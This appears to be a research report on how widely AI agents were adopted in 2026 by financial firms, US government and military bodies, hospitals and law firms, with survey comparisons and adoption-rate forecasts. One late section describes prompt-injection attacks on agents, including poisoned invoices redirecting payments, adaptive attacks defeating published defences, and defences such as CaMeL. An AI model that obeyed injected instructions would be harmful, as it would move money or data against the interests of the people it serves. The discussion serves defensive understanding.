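The 91 firms that did not finish the survey may have had less to report about agents. The share of all 196 firms using agents would be 43% if none of those 91 did and 89% if all of them did. The true figure is probably much closer to 80%, the share among firms that finished, than to 43%, but the survey data are not enough to determine it.

The firms that responded to the regulators' survey, 75% of which used AI, were probably also larger than most. A UK government survey a few months later, in early 2025, found that only 21% of firms in finance and real estate used AI of any kind, according to the government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*. The plan attributes much of the gap to size, since large firms across the economy were more than twice as likely as small ones to use AI. Including real estate may also have lowered the government's figure.

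Firms surveyed by their own regulators may also report a lower level of autonomy for an agent when the definition allows it, because they might expect questions about an agent they describe as broadly autonomous. DIGIT reported that the regulators presented the results as evidence about the participating firms, not a comprehensive assessment of the industry.

### How fast AI of any kind spread

The earlier surveys in the series did not measure agents in this way, but they did measure the use of AI of any kind. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that 58% of firms used AI in 2022 and 75% in 2024. The figure for 2026 was 86%. The share of non-users therefore fell from 42% to 14% in four years, which means about 24% of the remaining non-users adopted AI each year (1 − (14/42)^(1/4)). The rate was about 23% a year between 2022 and 2024 and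 25% between 2024 and 2026.

This is more than twice the rate at which US households adopted mobile banking (11% a year) and about five times the rate at which EU enterprises adopted the cloud (5% a year). The logistic slope was 0.37 a year, compared with 0.15 to 0.28 for the cloud and mobile services.

The regulators warned that differences in the respondents and in the scope of the surveys limit comparisons between years. The number of responses rose from 118 in 2024 to 196 in 2026, and AI use varied enough between types of firm that a change in the mix of respondents could distort the trend. In 2024, 95% of insurers used AI, compared with 57% of the firms that run exchanges, payment systems and similar infrastructure. A sample split evenly between those two groups would have shown 76% using AI, and one with three insurers for every infrastructure firm would have shown about 86%. A change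 in the mix could in principle explain the whole rise from 2024 to 2026, although a change that large is unlikely.

The 24% also measures a shallow kind of adoption, since a single fraud-detection model makes a firm a user, and many firms had such models long before chatbots existed. In 2024 the most common type of model in the survey was gradient boosting, an older statistical method that combines many simple decision rules. By 2026 generative AI, which produces text, images or code, made up 56% of reported systems. The rate is therefore a better measure of how quickly firms try something called AI than of how quickly they let agents act.

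Firms' plans predicted overall AI adoption well. In 2022, 58% of firms used AI and another 14% planned to, for a total of 72%, and the 2024 survey found 75% using it. In 2024, another 10% planned to start within three years, which would have brought the total to 85%, and it reached 86% in two years. Individual bank customers predicted their own use of mobile banking less reliably. Firms may be better at predicting their own behaviour because their plans come with budgets and staff, though changes in which firms responded could also explain the match.

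Autonomy is harder to compare over time. The 2024 survey found that 2% of AI uses had fully autonomous decision-making, and in 2026, 2% of firms had broadly autonomous agents. The first figure counts individual uses of any AI and the second counts firms with at least one such agent, so comparing them can't show whether autonomy grew.

### Why surveys of agents disagree

Other surveys of financial firms give very different figures for agent adoption. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance reported in April 2026 that 52% of firms were adopting agentic AI and 23% had reached mature stages. In June the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, reported that 62% had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. American Banker, a trade publication, found 18% actively deploying them.

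| Survey | Who answered | Share with agents | Further measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA, October 2026 | 105 UK financial firms | 80% | 46% let agents act within set rules; 2% gave them broad autonomy |
| Cloud Security Alliance, June 2026 | Financial firms | 62% | 93% of firms with agents gave them autonomy, or about 58% of all firms |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, April 2026 | Traditional institutions and fintechs in many countries | 52% | 23% at mature stages |
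| American Banker | Banking industry | 18% | – |

The sharpest conflict is between the Cloud Security Alliance's 93% and the UK survey's 2%, and wording explains most of it. "Autonomy" can mean that an agent takes any action by itself, or that it acts with almost no supervision. If it means any of the top three levels in the UK survey, at least 57% of the 84 UK firms with agents gave them autonomy, because 48 had constrained execution. If no firm had agents at more than one of those levels, the figure would be (48 + 23 + 2)/84, or 87%. The 93% is only a little above that range.

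The two surveys are probably biased in opposite directions. The Cloud Security Alliance's members include companies that sell security products, and they gain if firms believe that autonomous agents are widespread and need controlling. UK firms answering their regulators have a reason to sound careful. Neither effect can be measured from the published figures, but an industry group's survey is likely to report more autonomy than a regulator's.

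Cambridge's 23% does not measure autonomy. A bank that has given every employee an agent could be mature in its use of agents even if they only draft recommendations. "Adopting" could also include firms still running trials, while American Banker's "actively deploying" sounds stricter and may leave them out. The Cambridge sample is international and includes many fintechs, which tend to have fewer old systems to connect.

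Most of the apparent rise across these surveys, from 52% in April to 62% in June and 80% in October, probably comes from comparing different firms' answers to different questions, though some of it may be real growth. Joining the April and October figures as if they came from one survey gives a yearly conversion rate of 1 − (20/48)² ≈ 83%, more than three times the rate for AI of any kind in the UK surveys.

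The same problem makes it hard to judge an earlier forecast. *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (The Star, December 2025) reported Gartner's prediction that 40% of all financial services firms would be using AI agents by the end of 2026. That figure looks too low compared with the UK, Cambridge and Cloud Security Alliance surveys, but too high compared with American Banker's 18%. It may well be too high if "all" includes every small broker and adviser, since only about a fifth of UK finance and real estate firms used any AI in early 2025. Gartner also expected more than 40% of agentic AI projects across industries not to last, which a survey of current use alone would not detect.

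### Banks and their customers' agents

In October 2026 several large US banks restricted the AI agents that customers use to access their accounts. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, said the bank would not let outside agents move money or pay bills from customer accounts (PYMNTS, *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). Within a week, four of the biggest US banks were turning away agents that used customers' logins (PYMNTS, *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*, 2026). Morgan Stanley had also begun blocking outside agents, Mills reported for Axios, although a spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms.

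Most of these banks did not ban agents completely. Citi, for example, bars outside agents from logging in or making transactions, but lets customers give certain data-sharing services read-only access (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Mills found that most banks had authorised read-only access or were moving towards it. Banks already gave similar access to budgeting apps such as Quicken. The banks are holding out on payments, but mostly not on account viewing. Mobile banking customers made the same distinction, since many more of them checked balances by phone than paid bills.

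**The banks' reasons**

Most banks' rules already required customers to log in themselves, so an agent that logs in with a customer's password breaks the rules even if the customer approves. Many banks cannot tell whether the customer directed an agent's activity, and one bank executive told Axios that their bank struggled to distinguish an authorised agent from one that had gained access by itself. Some agents had also contacted banks' call centres.

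Bank of America said it would keep its limits while it worked out who is liable for payments an AI authorises. It also wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and it is working with agent providers so that customers can trace money an agent has moved.

Banks also have a commercial reason to object to agents. According to Albu, US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more. If an agent moved $10,000 from a checking account that pays no interest to an account elsewhere that pays 4%, the customer would gain $400 a year and the bank would lose a cheap source of money to lend. The loss would be large if many customers did this. A bank that feared losing deposits would therefore have reason to object even to an agent that was well secured against fraud.

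Customers benefit from transfers that cost the bank money, so blocking their AI agents protects the bank's profits as well as their accounts. Blocks also don't stop people from sharing passwords with agents, since banks struggle to tell software from a person. Beliūnas (2026) argued in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that customers who let agents in may now bear the losses because of how Regulation E, a US rule, treats a shared password.

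Regulation E limits customers' losses from unauthorised transfers. It generally does not protect a customer who gave their login to the person who made the transfer, unless the customer had already told the bank that the person no longer had permission. If an agent counts as such a person, a customer who shares a password with it could be liable for its mistakes. It is less clear who would pay if a thief used prompt injection to redirect a payment, because the customer authorised the agent but not the thief. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reported that financial services lawyers expect such cases to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

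In November Wells Fargo told customers that they are responsible for what their AI agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). The bank's terms can make customers responsible only if the law allows it.

Regulators had not settled on a common approach to agents by the end of 2026. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that US federal banking agencies excluded agentic AI from their guidance during the year, while state attorneys general urged Congress to do the opposite. Banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). In early December, regulators were reportedly examining whether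 banks' policies on liability for agents were unfair (*Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, PYMNTS, 2026).

The UK has relied on existing rules so far. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said in 2025 that the FCA would use its rules on senior managers to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing, and its consumer duty to make firms put customers' interests first. *The Mills Review*, a 2026 FCA study of AI in retail finance led by Sheldon Mills, argued that regulators must change as firms adopt autonomous tools, and the FCA plans to adapt its framework. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control agents, individually and in groups.

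On 16 November, financial officials on opposite sides of the world raised the same two problems, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026): how to keep firms accountable for the agents they deploy, and how a firm can tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move money.

Establishing what a customer authorised an agent to do is partly a technical problem. According to PYMNTS's report on a banking conference, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. A separate digital key for the agent would help, especially with a record of the customer's instructions, such as permission to pay the electricity company up to $200 a month. The bank could then refuse a payment of $300, or one to anybody else. Some disputes would remain,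 because the key would not show whether the customer wanted a particular $150 payment.

Some of the banks that block agents are also helping to design an official way for Meta's agent to access accounts, according to Beliūnas. JPMorgan's ban also covers "unvetted" agents, which leaves room for vetted ones. Several executives told Axios that they would need to find a middle ground because customers will want to use agents.

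Some smaller banks have gone further and already give agents access to accounts (Yang, *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*). This could put pressure on the large banks, which were more likely to offer online banking when their local rivals did. But it would do so only if customers start to move their money, and smaller banks hold a small share of deposits. A forecast question limited to the 25 largest banks would miss these early adopters.

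## AI agents in government, defence, hospitals and law firms in 2026

No survey outside finance seems to sort agents by the four levels of autonomy used in the UK regulators' survey. Public figures for other institutions count AI tools, the people who use them or, in the US military, the agents that staff have built. Most of these tools appear to be at the lowest level, decision support.

### Civilian government

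US agencies list their AI uses in an annual inventory compiled by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The 2025 inventory has 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, puts the growth at 69%. It reports that 351 uses made up 16.5% of the 2024 list, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. Agencies probably added late entries to that list after the first count.

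NASA's increase inflates the growth on either count. It reported 425 uses, up roughly 2,260% according to FedScoop, so it must have listed about 18 the year before. Without NASA, the growth on Brookings' count falls to about 50%.

The inventory can't provide a yearly conversion rate because it counts uses rather than users. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report off-the-shelf commercial products in bulk, so a department-wide chat assistant may count for no more than one small custom project. The Defense Department does not have to report at all.

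Many of the listed federal uses of AI are not yet in regular operation. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that about half (1,818) were in use or on trial. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were still in trials or earlier stages.

Agencies labelled 445 uses of AI, or 12.3%, "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for an important decision. The label is the closest thing to a measure of autonomy, but it reflects how much a decision depends on AI, not how freely the AI can act. A model that scores benefit claims could be high-impact even if a clerk enters every decision by hand. Agencies must describe their safeguards for high-impact uses, such as testing, monitoring and a way to appeal, but Brookings found that more than 85% of those in operation lacked some of this information.

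Reported uses of generative AI at 11 federal agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, or from about 6% to 25% of all their AI uses, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025).

Security approval probably delays agencies less than it did in the early years of the cloud, because FedRAMP, the review that cloud-based AI services normally go through, has become much faster. In interviews with federal technologists, Brookings found other obstacles, including a shortage of AI staff, managers who avoid risk, and low public trust. Agencies also start planning their budgets a year and a half before the money arrives, and AI changes a lot in that time. Among the AI uses in full operation for which agencies gave details, contractors helped build 72%, so an agency that can test a tool with its own staff may still need a contract to put it into service.

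Figures for the UK government are scarcer. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (October 2026) examined barriers to AI through 3,503 interviews, but only with businesses. The National Audit Office surveyed government bodies in autumn 2023 and found that 37% had deployed AI, but that survey is too early to be evidence about agents.

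### The US military

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, launched a shared AI platform called GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, promised AI on the desktops of 3 million employees, service members and contractors by the end of that week (DefenseScoop, 2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told everyone to log in and use it immediately. The launch was so sudden that some army staff wondered whether the pop-up advertising it was a cyberattack (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT*).

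Officials gave DefenseScoop most of the running totals below. The department's digital and AI office published the figure for 26 June (CDAO, 2026).

| Date | People who had used GenAI.mil | Share of 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, before launch | 80,000 (any generative AI) | 3% |
| Early February 2026 | 1.1 million | 37% |
| 23 April 2026 | 1.2 million | 40% |
| 12 June 2026 | 1.5 million | 50% |
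| 26 June 2026 | 1.6 million | 53% |
| 22 September 2026 | 1.7 million | 57% |

More than a third of the workforce tried GenAI.mil within two months, and the next 20 percentage points took more than seven months. Even at that slower pace, about 45% of the people who hadn't tried it would do so within a year. But these totals can't fall, because someone who logged in once in December still counts. By September, about 500,000 people, or 17% of the workforce, used generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). An order from the top therefore got many people to try the tool but far fewer to rely on it.

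These totals are inconsistent with a headline figure from the same week of more than 2 million users in seven days (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). One of the two must be out of date or based on a different way of counting people.

Staff can also build their own agents on GenAI.mil by describing them in plain language. They had made 100,000 by 23 April, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), and CDAO reported "hundreds of thousands" by late June. The tool can produce agents that draft notes before meetings or turn a project plan into a checklist, according to the small news site Claw Times. These are decision-support agents. No public figure shows how many people still use the agents they built, or how many agents can send a message or change a record without approval.

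In September the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it was rethinking how to fit agents into its work. He was worried about a shortage of computing capacity, which could limit the use of agents even where nobody objects.

GenAI.mil is for unclassified work. The department added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August and allowed staff to use them with sensitive but unclassified information. OpenAI had announced the plan nearly seven months earlier, on 9 February, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). It is unclear how much of the delay was due to security review.

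Classified work needs separate clearance. On 1 May the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (*Classified Networks AI Agreements*). The clearance covers networks for secret data and the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026). Nearly five months later, a senior official still described extending leading models to secret and top-secret networks as a plan, so the date of clearance doesn't reliably show when use begins. There are no public figures on use for either kind of network. In July, Senator Warren's office criticised how little the department had disclosed about its use of these tools (*Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026).

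### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. The military had reportedly used Claude in its attack on Venezuela and the capture of Nicolás Maduro. The department then cut off Anthropic over a dispute about terms of use, not because department staff were cautious about AI.

Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude to wage lethal autonomous warfare or to put Americans under mass surveillance. In January 2026, Hegseth told his department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. In February the president also ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's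 technology.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply-chain risk, a designation that lets the department exclude a product under procurement law. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, a period that ended on 2 September.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk twice, under different laws, according to Anthropic's court brief (Anthropic, 2026), and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. A federal judge in California blocked one in March. In August she found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism (Huamani, 2026).

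A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it doing national security work that the department believed the contract allowed. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision leaves US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

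The department did accept some limits from OpenAI, whose agreement prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*. The dispute with Anthropic was therefore probably as much about who enforces the limits as about the limits themselves. Other institutions that rent AI models, such as banks and hospitals, depend on their suppliers in a similar way, and may have no say when a supplier changes what its model will do.

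The Pentagon wanted to use Claude on its own terms, so it was not a holdout. The dispute did not visibly slow its use of AI, because GenAI.mil had never offered Claude and eight other companies got clearance for classified networks. A forecast that the Pentagon would still be using Claude in late 2026 would probably have been wrong, while one about its use of AI in general would have been right. Forecasting questions about institutions should therefore name a kind of tool rather than a brand, unless they are specifically about the brand.

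### Hospitals

The most common new AI tool in US hospitals is the ambient scribe, which listens to a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the clinical note. The scribe is decision support because the doctor reviews the draft. In *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025), the Peterson Health Technology Institute expected scribes to be among the fastest-adopted technologies in healthcare history.

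Estimates of how widely AI scribes have spread depend on whether they count any adoption or only full deployment. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI use case all health systems are adopting* describes a survey of 43 health systems (groups that run hospitals and clinics), all of which had at least begun to adopt scribes. Only 14% had fully deployed them, according to the software firm IntuitionLabs. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) used data from Epic, the largest US supplier of patient records software. Vanderbilt University's *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) followed one launch closely.

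| Measure of scribe adoption | Share |
|---|---|
| Health systems that had at least begun, autumn 2024 | 100% |
| Hospitals on Epic whose health system had adopted a scribe or was installing one, June 2025 | 63% |
| Vanderbilt clinicians who had used the scribe, 11 weeks after launch | about 51% |
| Vanderbilt visit notes that involved the scribe, 11 weeks after launch | 20% |
| Health systems with full deployment, autumn 2024 | 14% |

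The 63% is 1,744 of the 2,784 hospitals that use Epic's software. If no other hospital had a scribe, the national share would be 27%. The study also counted every hospital in a health system as an adopter once the system had started, which overstates use where the rollout was partial.

After adjusting for size, workload and other differences, the study found scribe adoption of 70% among nonprofit hospitals, 45% among government hospitals and 29% among for-profit ones. One company can own dozens of for-profit hospitals, so their lower rate may come from a few companies' decisions. Hospitals with healthier finances were also more likely to have scribes.

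The benefits look real but small. A study of five academic medical centres found that AI scribes cut the time clinicians spent on documentation by 16.0 minutes and their total time in the records system by 13.4 minutes, according to the American Hospital Association's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026). The association's summary gives no time unit for these savings, which are presumably per working day. Clinicians with scribes also saw 0.49 more patients a week.

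Doctors seem to value scribes more than these savings suggest. At Vanderbilt, 91% of survey respondents said they would be disappointed to lose the tool, although only 22% of those asked responded. Stanford's health system expected 30% adoption by mid-2026 and got 48%, according to *Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned* (Bruce, 2026).

The American Medical Association found that 81% of doctors used AI professionally in early 2026, up from 38% in 2023, according to Garewal (2026), in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*. Sources disagree about the results of a survey of 120 health systems. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) reported that 75% were using at least one AI application, up from 59% a year earlier. Garewal described the same 75% as having implemented AI or planning to, which would make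 actual use lower.

Much less is known about agents that act in patient records or billing. A constrained agent might choose the billing codes for a routine visit and submit the claim, but pass unusual cases to a person. In August 2025 Epic announced AI assistants for clinicians, patients and billing staff. But no public survey gives the share of hospitals that let software submit claims or change a patient's record without a person's approval. The number of AI tools a hospital uses doesn't show this either. *Where AI Adoption Is Growing for Health Systems* (Asser, 2026) reports that half of the 120 health systems had at least three AI tools, up from 30% a year earlier, but all of those tools could be ones that only draft or predict.

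### Law firms

The American Bar Association's survey found that 11% of lawyers used AI in 2023 and 30% in 2024, LawNext reported. About 21% of non-users therefore started within a year (1 − 70/89), more than twice the rate for the cloud between 2012 and 2019 (9% a year). Unlike with the cloud, large firms were ahead from the start. In 2024, 46% of lawyers in firms of 100 or more used AI, compared with 18% of solo lawyers, according to ABA Journal.

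The association's latest figures appear to be from 2024, but other surveys show that AI use kept growing. Among Texas lawyers, it rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026 (State Bar of Texas, *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024*, 2026). A survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals by the software company 8am found that use had more than doubled in a year to nearly 70% (LawNext, *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year*, 2026). The 8am figure is probably too high for lawyers as a whole, because it would mean that more than half of non-users started using AI within a year. The company sells to law firms, and its respondents included people who are not lawyers.

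Firms have adopted generative AI more slowly than individuals. The share of legal organisations using it rose from 14% in 2024 to 26% in 2025, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Survey* (2025). In a 2025 survey of nearly 600 firms, 80% were using or exploring it, but mostly in trials, according to Law360's *Law Firms Embrace AI, But Full Deployment Remains Rare*. The largest firms are again the exception. Among firms with at least 500 lawyers, all 40 that gave Bloomberg Law details of their technology used AI tools made for legal work in 2025 (*Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows*, 2026), though firms could choose which questions to answer.

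Lawyers' worries about AI resemble those they had about the cloud. Among Texas lawyers who chose not to use AI, 59% cited ethical concerns. Yet 63% of those who did use it used ChatGPT, a general product, while 30% used the most popular legal AI product. Data security was the top concern in the 8am survey, and 54% of firms had no structured AI training, according to the D.C. Bar. Lawyers did limit their use, relying on AI more for simple tasks than for confidential client work, according to Above the Law's *Lessons From The ABA’s Second Report* (2025).

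Courts have punished lawyers who filed AI output without checking it. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. In May 2025 a court-appointed official in California ordered two large firms to pay about $31,000 over a brief with false citations. Lawyers kept adopting AI, and their use nearly tripled between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. But these cases make it risky for a firm to let an agent file documents by itself, because the lawyer remains responsible for checking the output. No public survey shows how many firms use agents that can file documents, send emails to clients or move money.

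### The settings compared

The table shows how quickly non-users took up AI of any kind in the surveys with at least two comparable figures.

| Group and use | Years | Users, first and last year | Yearly conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lawyers, any AI | 2023–2024 | 11% to 30% | 21% |
| Texas lawyers, any AI | 2024–2026 | 30% to 62% | 26% |
| Legal organisations, generative AI | 2024–2025 | 14% to 26% | 14% |
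| US doctors, any AI | 2023–2026 | 38% to 81% | 33% |
| US health systems, at least one AI application | 2025–2026 | 59% to 75% | 39%, if none were only planning |
| US health systems, at least three AI applications | 2025–2026 | 30% to 50% | 29% |

The rate for UK financial firms, 24%, is within this range. With a sample of 120, each figure for the health systems has a sampling error of around 8 points either way, and no rate based on a single year is reliable.

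These rates cover any use of AI. There is too little evidence to calculate rates for agents that take actions. In the table below, "rare" means that a survey found low use or, where nobody has published a figure, that there is little public sign of use.

| Setting | Common | Rare | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian government | Staff chat assistants; tools that summarise and sort documents | AI as the principal basis for an important decision (12% of listed uses) | High-impact uses without required safeguards, though records are often incomplete |
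| US military | Chat assistants; staff-built agents for paperwork | Agents that act without approval (no figure) | Classified data on GenAI.mil; Claude in the department's systems, while the appeals ruling stands |
| US hospitals | Scribes that draft notes for a doctor to review | Agents that change records or submit claims by themselves (no figure) | Giving patient records to a supplier that has not signed the required privacy contract |
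| US law firms | Legal research and drafting | Agents that file documents or contact clients by themselves (no figure) | Relying on AI output that no lawyer has checked |
| Finance | Agents that advise staff (80% of UK firms in the regulators' survey) | Broad autonomy (2% of those firms) | Payments by customers' outside agents, at several large US banks |

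## Whether agents will spread faster or slower than the cloud did

In 2026, most AI agents at banks, hospitals, law firms and government departments draft or advise, and few act without a person's approval. One way to forecast how that will change is to start from the adoption rates of the cloud and mobile banking and adjust them for how agents differ.

About 5 to 11% of non-users began using the cloud or mobile banking for any purpose each year. For deeper uses, such as making mobile payments or relying mainly on mobile banking, the rate was about 4 to 6%. EU enterprises moved their accounts to the cloud more slowly. Between 2014 and 2025, about 3% of those that hadn't yet done so made the move each year.

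The rates for any use are the fairer comparison for agents limited to decision support or constrained execution. The rates for deeper use are fairer for agents with broad autonomy, the UK regulators' highest level. Agents with conditional autonomy fall in between.

### Why agents could spread faster

Moving to the cloud could be a large project, but an agent often arrives as an update to a program the firm already rents. Gartner forecast that 40% of enterprise applications would include agents for particular tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025, according to the anonymous blog Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026). But firms may not use the agents that come with their software. US regulators have cleared more than 1,200 AI medical devices, but hospitals routinely use fewer than 15% of the ones they bought, according to the newsletter ICCN's *The deployment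 has already happened*. Built-in agents should therefore raise the share of firms that use agents at all much more than the share that depend on them.

Trials are also cheap, and a bank that can try a system and drop it at a small loss often does better to try it than to wait. Google reported in May 2026 that a team of its agents had built an operating system for $916.92 in usage fees. In the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google had not published it. The fees leave out the experts' time, which is probably the larger cost of a serious trial. Trials also reveal little about rare, serious errors. If an agent makes one such error in every 10,000 payments, a trial of 500 payments has about a 5% chance of catching one.

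Agents improve faster than cloud services did. METR, which evaluates AI, estimates the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. Most forecasters expected this to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but models got there in April, according to the writer Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Better agents could raise the level that adoption eventually reaches.

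But fast improvement also gives holdouts a reason to wait for next year's version, and it makes testing harder. Developers can make weekly updates to an algorithm that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Stanford Medicine (2025) noted that by the end of a traditional clinical trial, the tool may no longer be the version that doctors tested.

Holdouts face pressure from rivals, as they did with online banking, and also from customers and attackers. The FCA's review of AI in retail finance found that one in five UK adults were already open to AI making decisions for them. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers can use AI without the slow organisational changes that a bank has to make. The South Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook reports in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (2026) that, in a case Google disclosed in September 2026, an intruder used AI to plan, build and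 run a large theft of login details in under six hours.

The FCA's review concluded that defenders will need many of the same capabilities as attackers. This mostly favours agents that detect fraud or freeze suspicious payments, and a person can undo a freeze. It gives banks little reason to let agents send payments.

AI of any kind spread through UK finance two to five times as fast as the cloud and mobile banking spread elsewhere. This speed is the combined result of cheap trials, built-in software and the other pressures, so forecasters shouldn't count it as an additional cause.

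### Why agents could spread more slowly

An agent's mistakes can be harder to undo than a cloud outage. Staff can usually wait for a failed cloud service to come back, but if an agent pays the wrong account, the money may be gone for good. Firms adopted the cloud even though leaked files were also an irreversible risk. They can also restrict agents to actions that staff can undo, for example by holding each payment for an hour, and cap the size of payments. Such limits amount to constrained execution, so the risk of irreversible mistakes is mainly a reason to expect slower adoption of agents with broad autonomy.

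Prompt injection still has no complete remedy. In October 2025 a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences for language models, adapting its attacks to each one. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. That December the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never be able to stop prompt injection completely.

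Newer models probably resist more attacks, but an attacker can keep trying. If one attempt in 1,000 works, a thief who sends 1,000 poisoned invoices has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999^1000).

A more promising approach is to assume that someone will fool the model and to limit the damage. Google DeepMind researchers proposed one such design, CaMeL, in 2025. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan for carrying it out. Another, which can't use tools, reads the untrusted documents and passes back items such as a name or a date. Ordinary software tracks where each item came from and blocks uses that the firm's rules forbid, such as emailing a file to an address found on a web page. Agents completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with this protection and 84% without it.

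CaMeL can't fully protect an agent that has to take a dangerous detail from an untrusted document. For example, an agent that pays invoices needs the account number on the invoice, so the firm has to check that number against its own supplier records or ask a person.

Lee recommended simpler limits on the same principle. A firm can let an agent view records but not change them, or draft messages but not send them, and enforce this in its systems rather than by telling the agent to ignore outside instructions. Limits like these remove much of the danger from low-autonomy agents, but a firm that wants broad autonomy has to grant the permissions that let a prompt injection do serious damage.

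Responsibility for agents' mistakes is also unsettled. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, predicts in *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for agents' purchases, which implies that neither has a settled one yet. The FCA's review warned that accountability becomes harder to trace as models change and firms rely on outside suppliers. Lee warned Korean firms that buying AI from a famous company does not excuse them if the AI leaks personal data.

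Fear of liability seems to have slowed hospitals' adoption of electronic records. Yet banks moved to the cloud despite unclear rules, and none of the firms that contributed to the FCA's review wanted to change the regime that holds senior managers responsible. A clear rule could also quickly remove much of the fear of liability.

Agents can work faster than people can check them. If each check takes two minutes, reviewing 1,000 actions takes more than 33 hours, which is over four eight-hour workdays. A firm can use the agent less, check only a sample of its actions, or let it act without being checked first. A shortage of reviewers slows the spread of agents that need approval, but it also gives firms a reason to grant more autonomy. There is little evidence on which effect is larger.

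The patchy monitoring in the UK survey suggests that firms check AI systems more before launch than afterwards. Hospitals had a similar problem with a sepsis-detection tool from Epic, the records supplier. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers have adopted the tool since 2017, that a later study found it performed poorly, and that nobody was formally monitoring it across sites. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, advises hospitals to compare a tool's real-world performance with the supplier's figures.

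Weak monitoring did not stop hospitals from adopting the sepsis tool, and skipping monitoring may even speed up early adoption by saving money. Monitoring matters more when agents have broad autonomy, because it then replaces approval as the main safeguard.

### Slow institutions and underestimated progress

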